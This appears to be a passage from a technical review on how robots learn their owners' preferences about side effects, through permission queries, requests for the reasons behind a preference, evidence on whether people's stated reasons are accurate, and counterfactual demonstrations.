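A halving search can ask about a distinction that will never affect what the robot does, such as whether the owner objects to breakage itself or to the shards that always come with it. Zhang and colleagues' cautious agent asks only about features that could change its plan, and it asks before anyone has to object.

They sort features into three groups. The robot knows that it may change the free features, such as its own position, and that it must not change the locked ones. It doesn't know whether it may change the unknown ones, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. A safely optimal policy is the best plan under these restrictions. To find it, the robot solves

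$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

where r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and x(s,a) is how often the plan is expected to do so, with later steps counting for less. Further constraints make x consistent with how the world works and set it to zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a building. If it takes the shortest route, it will walk over a carpet and dirty it. It could instead move box 1 or box 2 out of the way, or walk around both, and then go through door 2, which it would have to open. The boxes may contain something fragile. There is also a third box and a third door.

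Before asking anything, the robot works out which permissions could matter. It plans as if nothing were locked, notes which unknown features the best plan changes, then locks some of those and plans again.

| Features assumed locked | Best plan | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move box 1, open door 2 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Move box 2, open door 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
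| Carpet, door 2 | No safe plan | None |
| Carpet, boxes 1 and 2 | Walk around the boxes, open door 2 | Door 2 |

Zhang and colleagues call the four plans in this table dominating policies, because each is the best available under some set of permissions. The relevant features are the ones these plans change. No dominating policy changes box 3 or door 3, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

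Four relevant features have 16 possible combinations of locks, but the robot has to plan for only the five in the table. Crossing the carpet is the best plan when nothing is locked, and it stays the best as long as the carpet is free. The robot can therefore skip the seven combinations that lock only other features. Locking the carpet and door 2 rules out every plan, so the robot can also skip the three combinations that add more locks to those two. The last combination it can skip locks the carpet and box 2, which leaves the box 1 plan unaffected.

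Next, the robot chooses its question. Zhang and colleagues let it interrupt the user once and ask about up to k features, and the user says for each whether the robot may change it. Write u(q, C) for the value of the robot's best safe plan after asking about the features q, when the user in fact permits changes to the features C. The worst-case regret of q is

$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,C}\,\big[u(q',C) - u(q,C)\big],$$

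the most the robot could lose by asking q instead of some other question q′ of the same size. The minimax-regret query is the one for which this loss is smallest.

To illustrate this rule, suppose the carpet route takes 4 minutes, the box 1 route 6, the box 2 route 7, and the walk around the boxes 10. A detour that changes nothing takes 20 minutes. The robot may ask about two features.

| Features in the question | Worst case: what the user permits | Time taken, against the best possible | Regret |
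|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door 2 | Box 1 and door 2 | 10 against 6 minutes | 4 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Box 1 and door 2 | 20 against 6 minutes | 14 |
| Box 1 and door 2 | Carpet | 20 against 4 minutes | 16 |
| Box 1 and box 2 | Carpet | 20 against 4 minutes | 16 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and door 2. A presentation of Zhang and colleagues' work gives "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?" as an example of a two-feature question. With these travel times, that would be one of the worst questions to ask, because permission to move a box is useless until the robot knows it may open the door behind that box.

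The rule comes from earlier work on learning rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer it to judging each plan by its worst possible outcome, which tends to produce overcautious plans. In the example, judging by worst outcomes also gives the robot no reason to prefer any of the four questions, because if the user permits nothing, the robot takes the 20-minute detour whatever it asked. Regret does distinguish between the questions, because it compares the robot's result with what it could have achieved under the same permissions. Regan and Boutilier also showed that a very rough idea of the rewards is often enough for a good or even optimal plan, if the questions focus on the rewards that affect the choice.

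Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty and crossing bare floor usually did, so the robot could benefit from permission to cross carpets. A carpet-free route along the edge ensured that it had a safe plan. Over 1,500 layouts, the method matched an exhaustive search wherever the researchers ran both, and it was much faster for larger questions. They also compared it with a greedy method, which adds features to the question step by step according to where the current question would do worst.

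The greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but did worse when it could ask about more, with the widest gap at four of ten relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about almost all of them, even a random choice worked well. In a three-carpet example from the same presentation, the greedy pair of features leaves a worst-case regret of 10, compared with 1 for the best pair. So the extra computation is worthwhile mainly when there are many relevant features and the user will answer questions about only a few.

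### Finding any safe plan

The method above improves on a safe plan that the robot already has, but without the 20-minute detour, the robot would have none. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or establishes that none exists, and it tries to keep the expected number of questions low.

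In one of their examples, relabeled here with household objects, the robot has two plans. Both cross a rug, then one moves a vase and the other a lamp. The robot assigns the owner's permission a probability of 0.5 for dirtying the rug, 0.6 for moving the vase, and 0.6 for moving the lamp, and treats the three permissions as independent.

A natural approach is to pick the plan most likely to be safe and ask about the feature in it that she is most likely to permit. This means starting with the vase. If she permits it, the robot asks about the rug, and her answer settles the matter after two questions, because both plans need the rug. If she refuses, the robot asks about the lamp. A second refusal rules out both plans after two questions, and a permission leads to a third question, about the rug. The expected number of questions is

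$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2) = 1.2 + 1.04 = 2.24.$$

Now suppose that the robot starts with the rug. If the owner refuses, no plan is left and it stops after one question. If she permits it, the robot asks about the vase and stops if she permits that too. Otherwise it needs a third question, about the lamp. This gives

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 3 = 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7.$$

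Starting with the vase is the main mistake. Even if the robot turned to the rug immediately after a refusal, the average would fall only to 2.2.

To find a good order of questions in larger problems, Zhang and colleagues use two set-cover problems. The aim in each is to pick a few items so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. The first collection contains the sets of features that each plan changes: {rug, vase} and {rug, lamp}. No safe plan exists once the owner has refused at least one feature from each set. The second collection contains the smallest groups of features whose refusal would block every plan: {rug} and {vase, lamp}. Once she has permitted at least one feature from each group, the robot has a safe plan.

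A feature is worth asking about if either answer would deal with many of the remaining sets. Let p be the probability that the owner permits a change to feature φ. The simpler of their two scoring rules is

$$h(\varphi) = p\,\frac{\text{blocking groups containing } \varphi}{\text{blocking groups left}} + (1-p)\,\frac{\text{plans containing } \varphi}{\text{plans left}}.$$

The rug scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and the vase and lamp each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. So the robot starts with the rug, which is the best choice.

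The rule can choose a poor order of questions when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose the owner permits the rug with probability 0.9 and the vase and lamp with probability 0.1 each. The rug still scores higher, 0.55 against 0.5, but starting with it takes 2.71 questions on average, while starting with the vase takes 2.09. The vase is the better start because a safe plan exists only 17 per cent of the time, and the quickest way to show that none exists is usually to hear the owner refuse the vase and then the lamp. The second scoring rule, which accounts for how likely a safe plan is, chooses this order.

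In tests on a six-by-six grid with walls and 10 to 14 carpets, both rules needed nearly as few questions as the best possible order. With 14 carpets, computing the best order took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either rule. Zhang and colleagues also tried a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets, where they could not compute the best order and gave the robot five seconds to list plans and blocking groups. There, the second rule came closest to a hypothetical questioner who knew every permission in advance and asked only the questions needed to settle the matter. Simpler rules did well in narrower conditions. For instance, a robot that looks only for a safe plan asks good questions when the owner permits most things.

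### Where the assumptions matter

Both planning methods assume that permissions are independent, so an answer about one box gives no information about another. In practice, permissions are rarely independent. If the vase and the lamp are both heirlooms, the owner will probably permit both or neither. If the two answers always match, the robot never needs to ask about the lamp after the owner refuses permission for the vase, and the average in the rug example falls from 1.7 questions to 1.5. Ignoring such links makes the robot ask unnecessary questions but doesn't make it less safe, because it still acts only on permissions that the owner has given explicitly. Zhang and colleagues suggest using links that are certain. For example, if all boxes are known to have the same status, the robot can ask about just one.

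Mistaken answers are more serious, because the guarantee of safety depends on them. Suppose again that each answer is right 90 per cent of the time, and that the owner permits both the rug and the vase. Given the robot's initial probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, there is still a 16 per cent chance that she wanted at least one of them left alone. The risk is higher for things that she rarely permits. If the initial probability is 0.1, then a "yes" is as likely to be a mistake as a real permission:

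$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5.$$

It makes sense for the robot to double-check only the permissions that its chosen plan will use, because a mistaken permission can lead to a broken vase, while a mistaken refusal usually just wastes time. In the example, if the errors are independent, a second "yes" to both questions cuts the risk from 16 to 2 per cent.

The robot and the owner also need to mean the same thing by a feature. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user understands the robot's features, and Bessiere and colleagues assume a shared vocabulary. But a question such as "may I change the carpet?" is ambiguous, because the robot may mean driving over it with dirty wheels while the owner imagines it moving the carpet to one side. The robot should name the specific change, such as "may I leave wheel marks on the carpet?", and its planner should then treat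 only that change as permitted. Naming the change doesn't help with features missing from the list, such as whether the cat has got out.

Finally, the methods assume that a permission holds in every context. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, and give the example of a user who lets the robot leave interior doors open as long as the exterior doors stay closed. The effect of one feature then depends on another, as with breakage and ownership. The robot can plan for combinations of values, but in the worst case there are as many combinations as states of the world.

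The robot may also be allowed to open some doors only if it closes them again before it finishes. In the switch example, the greedy method uses both parts of its question on door 2, asking whether the robot may open it and whether it must close it afterwards. The minimax-regret method asks about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step and a route across the carpet could save more. When such distinctions make planning too slow, the robot can assume that it must close every door it opens, even if the owner wouldn't always require it. This takes a little more time at each door but avoids leaving one open that the owner wants closed.

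## Asking the person to name the feature

Even an efficient search with contrasts takes several questions, and each one needs its own scene. The robot could instead ask the owner which feature she objected to. If the scene differs from an accepted one in eight ways, one correct answer to this feature query replaces three halving questions. But she may not know why she objected, or may give a plausible but wrong reason.

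### A comparison with a reason attached

Basu and colleagues taught a simulated car how people like to be driven by showing each person pairs of drives that start from the same situation and asking which she preferred. After each choice, they added a feature query, asking her which of the seven features in the car's reward was most responsible for her preference.

To learn from the reply, the car needs a model of how people pick a feature. Let θ_f be the reward weight of feature f, and Φ_f(A) the total of that feature over drive A. Basu and colleagues give the probability that she names f as

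$$P(f) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta'\,\theta_f\,|\Phi_f(A)-\Phi_f(B)|\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta'\,\theta_i\,|\Phi_i(A)-\Phi_i(B)|\big)}.$$

This has the same form as the noisily rational choice model, except that the person chooses among features. The larger β′ is, the more reliably she names the feature that contributed most.

As written, the formula works only for features that people like. Suppose the owner's weights are −4 for breakage and −0.5 for recolouring, and two scenes differ by one unit in each. With β′ = 1, she names breakage with probability

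$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.03.$$

The model assigns a 97 per cent probability to her blaming the colour, although she minds breakage eight times as much. A robot that heard "the breakage" would take it as evidence that she hardly minds breakage. Using the weight's magnitude, |θ_f|, corrects this, and the probability that she blames the breakage becomes e^4/(e^4 + e^0.5), or 0.97. Basu and colleagues evidently intended this, since the formula they used to estimate β′ from real answers takes the magnitude. The correction is essential for a side-effect penalty, where nearly every weight is negative.

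Oddly, under the magnitude version, an owner who prefers the scene with the intact vase despite its dustier shelf can still give the dust as her reason. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative that allows only features favouring the option she chose. They kept the comparison and the choice of feature as separate answers so that someone who gets the comparison wrong can still tell the car which feature matters.

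The car multiplies its belief b about the weights by the probability of both answers:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,P(\text{choice}\mid\theta)\,P(f\mid\theta).$$

The second factor can separate the penalties on breaking, redness, moving and noise, which comparisons with the red vase left equally likely. Basu and colleagues assumed β′ = 2.5 in their simulations. With that value, an owner who minds only breakage names it with probability e^2.5/(e^2.5 + 3), or 0.80, and names each of the other three features with probability 0.07. If she says "the breakage", the robot's belief in that penalty rises from 25 to 80 per cent.

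### Which pairs to show

Basu and colleagues chose each pair by the *volume removed*, meaning how much of the car's belief an answer is expected to rule out. If P(a) is the probability of answer a, averaged over everything the car still thinks possible, then hearing a removes a volume of 1 − P(a). The car can't know the answer beforehand, so it picks the pair with the highest expected value,

$$\sum_a P(a)\,\big(1-P(a)\big) = 1 - \sum_a P(a)^2.$$

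This score is high when the car can't predict the answer. An unpredictable answer is usually informative, but not if the person is guessing. If the two drives are identical, she chooses a drive and names a feature at random. All 14 possible replies are then equally likely, so the score reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/14, or 0.93, even though the car learns nothing from the answer. In the experiments, the car picked from 7,000 pre-generated pairs in which every drive was the best one under some plausible reward, which should have kept out most of these uninformative questions.

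The algorithm increasingly selected pairs that were close together and differed in very few features, moving towards one-feature contrasts without being instructed to. Basu and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why β rose from 1.6 to 5.65 in their pilot when people also named a feature. Participants also felt that naming a feature made comparing easier.

The rise in β doesn't have to mean that people made fewer mistakes, though, because β measures accuracy relative to the difference in reward between the options. Someone with β = 1.6 is right 83 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and someone with β = 5.65 is right equally often when they differ by only 0.28. If the algorithm showed people pairs whose rewards were that much closer, they may have made as many errors as before.

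In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, the car learned faster with feature queries than with comparisons alone. When the simulated people named features at random, the car did no better or worse than with comparisons alone.

Some people will have no single feature to name. Basu and colleagues assumed that a person says "I don't know" when all the features are about equally likely to be her answer. With seven features, this means that each has a probability between roughly 0.08 and 0.21. The car then learns only from the comparison. In a test with one true reward, allowing this answer raised the probability that the car assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. When the car also anticipated such replies when choosing its questions, to avoid wasted ones, the probability dropped to 0.23, about as bad as never asking for a feature. Basu and colleagues suspect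 that volume removed works badly with this model of the user. A designer who borrows the method should therefore accept "I don't know" as an answer but not try to anticipate it when choosing questions.

Ten students with at least a year's driving experience then tried the method. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with a feature query, and the car learned one reward from each set. In ten new situations, the students saw the best drive according to each reward and chose the one learned with feature queries 74 per cent of the time. The sample was small, and the set with feature queries produced 40 answers while the plain set produced 20, so the study doesn't settle whether asking for a reason teaches the car more than asking for a second comparison. In principle it can, because a choice among seven features carries up to 2.8 bits of information, while a choice between two drives carries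 at most one bit, the same as a fair coin toss.

### What the owner leaves unsaid

When the owner says that she minded the breakage, she doesn't mention the colour of the vase or the time of day. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, treat such omissions as evidence that the unmentioned features don't matter. They assume that a person who explains a choice is trying to teach and would have mentioned anything else that mattered.

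Their main example is picking mushrooms, which have six features, such as colour and smell, with three possible values each. The learner asks which of two mushrooms the person prefers, then which she prefers on each feature, and finally has her describe in words what mattered to the choice. It trains on the first two kinds of answer together by minimising

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{mushrooms}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{features}},$$

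where each L measures how badly the model predicts that kind of answer. Equal weighting, λ = 0.5, worked best.

The robot uses the owner's description to create extra training data. It swaps the values of the features she didn't mention between the two options and keeps her preference the same. Suppose she prefers an intact blue vase in the morning to a broken red one in the evening, and mentions only the breakage. The robot then adds three pairs she never saw, by swapping the color, the time of day, or both.

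| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to her | Intact, blue, morning | Broken, red, evening |
| Colour swapped | Intact, red, morning | Broken, blue, evening |
| Time swapped | Intact, blue, evening | Broken, red, morning |
| Both swapped | Intact, red, evening | Broken, blue, morning |

With m unmentioned differences there are 2^m − 1 new pairs, so if the person names one of eight differences, the other seven yield 127. Red now appears on the preferred side as often as on the rejected side, and so does evening. Training on all four rows therefore doesn't push a reward model to put weight on either. The ten blue vases earlier had the same effect by chance.

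Peng and colleagues considered two readings of her silence about colour. It could mean that colour never matters to her, so the learner could fill in any colour, or that these two colours didn't matter in this choice, which only justifies swapping them. They chose the second reading because it was more cautious.

Even that can mislead the robot. Suppose the owner's weights are −4 for breakage and −1 for a loud crash, and she compares a broken vase that crashed with an intact one that didn't. She mentions only the breakage, because it matters much more to her than the noise. The robot swaps the noise between the two outcomes and records that she prefers an intact vase with a crash to a vase that broke silently, which is true because a penalty of 1 is smaller than a penalty of 4. But a model trained on the two pairs gives noise no weight, because her preference stays the same whichever side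 the crash is on. The robot will then do nothing to avoid loud crashes. When she doesn't mention a feature, the robot should infer only that it did not decide this choice, and test it separately before letting its penalty fall to zero.

In simulations with perfect answers, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than comparisons alone, and each of its two parts also helped on its own. Peng and colleagues varied how many of the six mushroom features mattered, and the gain was largest when only one did. In that case, the features a person leaves unnamed are most informative, since five are ruled out at once.

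They also tested the method on real language, using descriptions that people had written in an earlier study about booking flights. GPT-4 listed which of eight features each description mentioned. The method again beat plain comparisons, even though some descriptions were as loose as "more stops good, but long length of stops bad".

Finally, 36 people answered questions about mushrooms, 12 for each kind of query, and their answers gave the same ranking of methods as the simulations. But the researchers had assigned the preferences and taught participants to calculate how tasty each mushroom was from a table of weights, so participants knew exactly which features counted. The study shows that people can report a reason when they have it in a table, but an owner who winces at a crash has no such table.

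### Reasons in ordinary sentences

A robot can swap colours between two scenes only if it stores colour as a separate entry, which a camera image does not provide. Hwang and colleagues had a reward model that followed colour when it should have learned to pick the larger cube. They let the person give the reason in a sentence, then use that sentence to separate the features the network has learned.

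A language model, which stays fixed during training, turns the task description into a list of numbers θ and the reason into another list ψ of the same length. A second network, the one being trained, turns the robot's behaviour into a list φ. The reward is the product φ·θ. The method then divides φ into the part that points along the reason and everything else:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

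Each part contributes its own share of the reward, φ∥·θ and φ⊥·θ. Suppose each list has two numbers, with ψ = (1, 0) for "the cube is larger" and θ = (0.8, 0.6) for the task. Suppose also that the network's first number is 2 for the large cube and 1 for the small one, and that its second number tracks colour, with 3 for red and 1 for blue.

| Cube picked up | Reward along the reason | Remaining reward | Total |
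|---|---|---|---|
| Large and red (training) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Small and blue (training) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Large and blue (test) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Small and red (test) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The network ranks the training pair correctly, but more than half of the gap comes from colour, and it gets the test pair wrong. Hwang and colleagues prevent this by training the network so that the part of the reward along the stated reason explains the preference by itself and the remaining reward does not. A strict version pushes the remaining rewards of the two runs to be equal, which in the example would leave the large blue cube ahead by 1.6 to 0.8. A looser version only requires the gap along the reason to be bigger than the gap in the remainder. Both versions include another term that keeps the reason from accounting for the whole reward.

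The table below shows how often the learned rewards ranked pairs correctly after the misleading colours switched sides. In the last test, the misleading colour was the background colour. All three models were trained on several tasks at once.

| Test | No reasons | Strict version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, two training tasks, numerical inputs | 60% | 82% | 63% |
| Picking, four training tasks, numerical inputs | 71% | 77% | 60% |
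| Picking, four training tasks, camera images | 53% | 96% | 96% |
| Pushing, misleading background, camera images | 37% | 71% | 79% |

Reasons helped most with images, where ordinary training had done worst, but they didn't always help. In the second test, the looser version did worse than training without reasons, and on a pulling task in the same group, the strict version scored 86 per cent against 91 without reasons. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to the data. The cube runs differed in little besides size and colour, and one reason covered every pair, so it made sense to force everything else to be equal. In the pushing test, people could have had several reasons for a preference, and forcing equality discarded differences that mattered. A stated reason therefore works best when the pair it explains already differs in little more than one feature.

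Removing the requirement on the remaining reward cut average accuracy in the two-task setting from 87 to 73 per cent, so the gain depends on training the network what to ignore. Reasons also made extra data more useful. With 2,000 preferences per task instead of 1,000, the strict version reached 91 per cent on picking, compared with 69 per cent for the model without reasons. The strict version still scored 78 per cent when only a quarter of the preferences came with reasons.

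A reason can carry over to a new task because the same sentence produces the same ψ in any task. Hwang and colleagues trained the reward on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall to a goal. They then tested it on lifting the puck to a goal with no wall, a task for which the training data included no preferences. The reward ranked 66 per cent of pairs correctly with the strict version and 63 per cent with the looser one, compared with 55 per cent without reasons. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the transfer is modest.

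All of these reasons came from a program rather than a person. For the cubes, it attached "the cube is larger" to every preference. For most of the other tasks, it drew a reason at random, favouring the parts of the true reward that contributed most to the preferred run's lead. It computed each contribution as the weight times the signed difference, so avoiding a breakage weighted at −4 counts as an advantage of 4, and the sign problem in Basu and colleagues' formula doesn't arise. Every reason was therefore true of the reward behind the preference. Whether the method would work in a home depends on how often the reasons an owner gives are true of the reward behind their own preferences.

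### Do people know why they object?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct awareness of how they reach their judgements. In their best-known study, 52 shoppers chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked.

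In another of their experiments, which comes closer to the owner's objection, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other, while his accent, appearance and mannerisms stayed essentially the same. Students who saw the cold version found all three irritating and said that these had made them like him less. In fact, they disliked him for his coldness, and that dislike made them find his accent irritating. A machine trained on their stated reasons would have learned to penalise foreign accents.

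People also name things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson played power-saw noise outside a room where students were watching a film. The noise had no detectable effect on the students' ratings, but 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer "why?" by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. That would explain why people cite noise as a reason for disliking a film but don't cite a stocking's position as a reason for liking the stocking.

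Nisbett and Bellows tested this directly. They had women read a job application and varied five details about the applicant, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. When the women judged her intelligence, their reports of how much each detail influenced them correlated 0.94 with its actual influence. When they judged how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Outsiders who had never seen the application and guessed how such details affect people were about as accurate as the women on both judgments. On this view, the robot would learn nothing from asking the owner that it couldn't learn from asking her neighbour.

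Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that some people may have been right that a different factor mattered more than the one the researchers varied. *Telling Just What We Know*, from 2025, argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection have often misread it, because they mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper can know that she chose a pair for its sheerness, in the sense that she was attending to the sheerness, without knowing what drew her attention to that pair.

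Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, revived the question with an effect called choice blindness. A participant picks the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly hands over the other photo and asks why the participant chose it. Many people don't notice the switch and explain a choice they never made, sometimes by pointing to something that only the rejected face has. When a robot asks its owner for a reason, even a fluent and specific answer may therefore describe whatever scene is in front of the owner at that moment, rather than the feature they objected to.

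Moral judgements raise a different doubt. Stanley (2019) describes an experiment by Haidt and colleagues in which people read about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once. In the story, nobody is harmed. Most readers condemned the act and cited harm anyway, and when the experimenter pointed out that the story excluded harm, most still insisted that the act was wrong. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding, and some take it to show that the feeling comes first and people look for reasons afterwards.

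Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) dispute that reading in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. A reader may not believe a story's claim that an act was harmless, and if she doesn't, she gives her actual reason when she cites harm. She may also object to the risk the pair took, even if no harm resulted. Likewise, an owner could object when the robot carries her vase over a tiled floor, even if the vase doesn't break. If she says "because of the breakage", a robot that checks its record will find no breakage and might discard her answer. She objects to the chance of breakage, which is missing from the robot's list of features.

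The most favourable evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In each of three studies, roughly 240 people made 100 choices between two homes or two films, described in a table of nine attributes. The researchers worked out from the choices how much weight each person put on each attribute, then compared this with what the person reported.

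The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Without the people who looked at one attribute and said so, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other people who saw the same choices, and earned money for accuracy, did worse at guessing the weights, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Nisbett and Wilson had said they would need to see such a gap before they credited anyone with self-knowledge. On average, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

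Morris and colleagues point out that the tables spelled out every attribute, which a real scene doesn't do, and that little was at stake. Participants had also been told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and no questionnaire or test could predict who would do well.

Parents choosing a school had less insight. In one of the studies in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the weights that parents said they used would have led to a different school in 16 per cent of 2,828 choices. The average correlation between how important parents said an attribute was and the weight their choices revealed was only 0.39. But this correlation compares parents with one another, so it is low if parents who call class size important don't give it more weight than other parents do. Morris and colleagues' correlation measures whether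 each person knew which attributes counted most in her own choices, which is closer to the case of a robot that serves a single owner.

The evidence supports asking when the features are visible, few and plausible, as breakage and noise are, but supports it much less when the real influence is something people wouldn't think to mention, such as the order in which the robot showed the scenes.

Basu and colleagues' answer model has a weakness, which is that it treats wrong answers as independent mistakes. With β′ = 2.5, hearing "the noise" twice raises the robot's confidence that noise is the problem from 25 to 98 per cent. But an owner who says "the noise" because it is a common thing to object to will say it every time, so the second answer adds no evidence. Inferring that a feature is irrelevant because the person didn't mention it is even riskier, because people leave out the influences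 they fail to notice.

### When a reason and a contrast disagree

Suppose the owner says that the crash upset her, and the robot checks by banging an intact vase down in its usual place. She doesn't mind. Assume that exactly one of the four features is to blame, and that the robot was 80 per cent sure it was noise after hearing her reason. If her verdicts on scenes are right 90 per cent of the time, this one lowers the probability of noise to 31 per cent, still slightly above the other three features at 23 per cent each. A second test with a different object and the same result lowers the probability of noise to 5 per cent. The robot should therefore doubt a named reason after one such contrast and usually reject it after two.

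The contrast deserves more trust here because it tests the judgement itself. She can react to the scene without knowing why she objects. But the robot should first check that it tested what she meant, since a vase set down hard may not sound like one that shatters.

A person's stated reason can be right, or partly right, even when her response to a contrast seems to contradict it. If the owner minds both breakage and noise but names only the noise, she will still object when the robot removes the noise, because the breakage remains. If she minds breakage only of her own things and says "it was mine", she will accept an intact vase of hers, because she objects to the combination of ownership and breakage. The robot should therefore try a different base scene before it dismisses her reason.

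Asking the person for a reason also works better than contrasts when the robot hasn't listed the relevant feature. Contrasts among colour, noise and position won't reveal that the vase was her grandmother's, but she can say so in a sentence. The robot can then add the feature to its list and build a contrast around it.

The robot can use her answer to choose the first contrast. If there are eight differences, only one is the cause, and her verdicts are correct, the robot can find the cause in three questions by halving the candidates each time. Asking for the reason and testing it takes two questions, plus up to three more if she was wrong, so asking saves questions on average if she is right more than two times in three. With 64 differences, halving takes six questions, and asking saves questions if she is right more than one time in three.

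Even after checking, a person's stated reason can conflict with what the contrasts show. The students who disliked the cold teacher judged his accent more harshly, and contrasts that varied his manner would have shown this, but few of them would want a machine to judge accents that way. An owner may object more to the same broken vase in the evening, when she is tired, and insist that the hour has nothing to do with it. A contrast correctly shows that the evening changes her verdict, but her stated reason is a better guide to how she wants the robot to behave. The robot can show her the two verdicts side by side and ask which she stands by.

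## Showing what the agent would have done in an edited scene

In the contrasts so far, the owner judged an edited scene. A robot can also edit a scene and check how its own behaviour changes. Its run in the edited scene is called a counterfactual demonstration. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) based a method for repairing robots on these demonstrations.

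The paper's example is a robot that learned in the factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. At home, its owner says "get my mug". Her mug is glass, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. She can see that it failed, but she can't tell whether the mug's material, its position or the table caused the failure.

### One failure, one demonstration, one question

The owner first demonstrates once how to fetch the glass mug. The robot then looks for a change to the scene that would have made it act as she did. It describes the starting scene s₀ as a list of features Φ(s₀), with an entry for each property of each object, such as the mug's material. A scene editor, which is a simulator or an image generator, changes some of the entries and produces the new scene. The robot runs its policy, the learned program that turns what it sees into actions, from that scene and compares its actions with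 hers. Among the edits that give a match, it picks the one that changes the fewest features:

$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\ \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(s_0)_i^j \neq \Phi(s_0^{\text{cf}})_i^j\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^{\text{h}}| < \epsilon \ \text{ at every step } t.$$

Here Δφ is the edit and s₀^cf is the edited scene. The sum counts how many properties j of objects i the edit changed. The robot's action at step t is a^cf, the owner's is a^h, and ε is the largest difference between them that still counts as a match.

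For the mug, the search might go as follows.

| Edit | Features changed | What the robot does | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Crashes into the table | No |
| Mug blue instead of clear | 1 | Crashes into the table | No |
| Coffee table removed | 1 | Reaches past the mug | No |
| Mug ceramic instead of glass | 1 | Fetches the mug | Yes |
| Mug ceramic and blue | 2 | Fetches the mug | Yes |

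The smallest edit that makes the robot succeed is changing the mug from glass to ceramic. The robot shows the owner the crash and the successful run side by side and asks whether the mug's material should matter. If she says no, it copies her demonstration once for each mug material the editor can produce, keeps her actions unchanged, and trains on all the copies. If she says yes, perhaps because she considers the glass object a cup and doesn't want it fetched when she asks for a mug, the robot trains only on what she showed it. If the robot still fails after training, the procedure starts again.

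One answer can replace many demonstrations. In the largest of the team's test environments, objects come in 81 colours and 29 shapes. A single demonstration becomes 81 if one object's colour is irrelevant, and 2,349 if its shape is irrelevant too. These copies are correct only if the same movements work in all of them. That is safe to assume for colour, but not always for shape or material. Peng and colleagues specify that the glass mug is similar in size and shape to the ceramic ones. A mug without a handle would need a different grip, so the robot would learn the wrong one from the owner's recorded actions.

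The search works much like delta debugging, with the robot as the program under test, so it can try hundreds of edits without asking the owner anything. It also handles failures with more than one sufficient cause. If the glass and an unfamiliar table would each make the robot crash, no single edit works, so the search tries pairs until it finds the one that changes both. If the robot crashes only when both are present, changing either one fixes the problem, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between the two edits. This is partly why Peng and colleagues have the person check the edit.

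### Twenty people and three simulated worlds

The team tested the method in three simulated environments. In one, an agent moved across an open plane to a coloured goal. In another, it picked up a key, unlocked a door and walked through to the goal. In the third, called VIMA, a robot arm placed one object on another. The team made the trained agents fail by changing an object's colour or shape, by adding a distracting object, or by changing something outside the editor's list, such as the goal's location. Twenty people judged 12 tasks each, for 240 responses.

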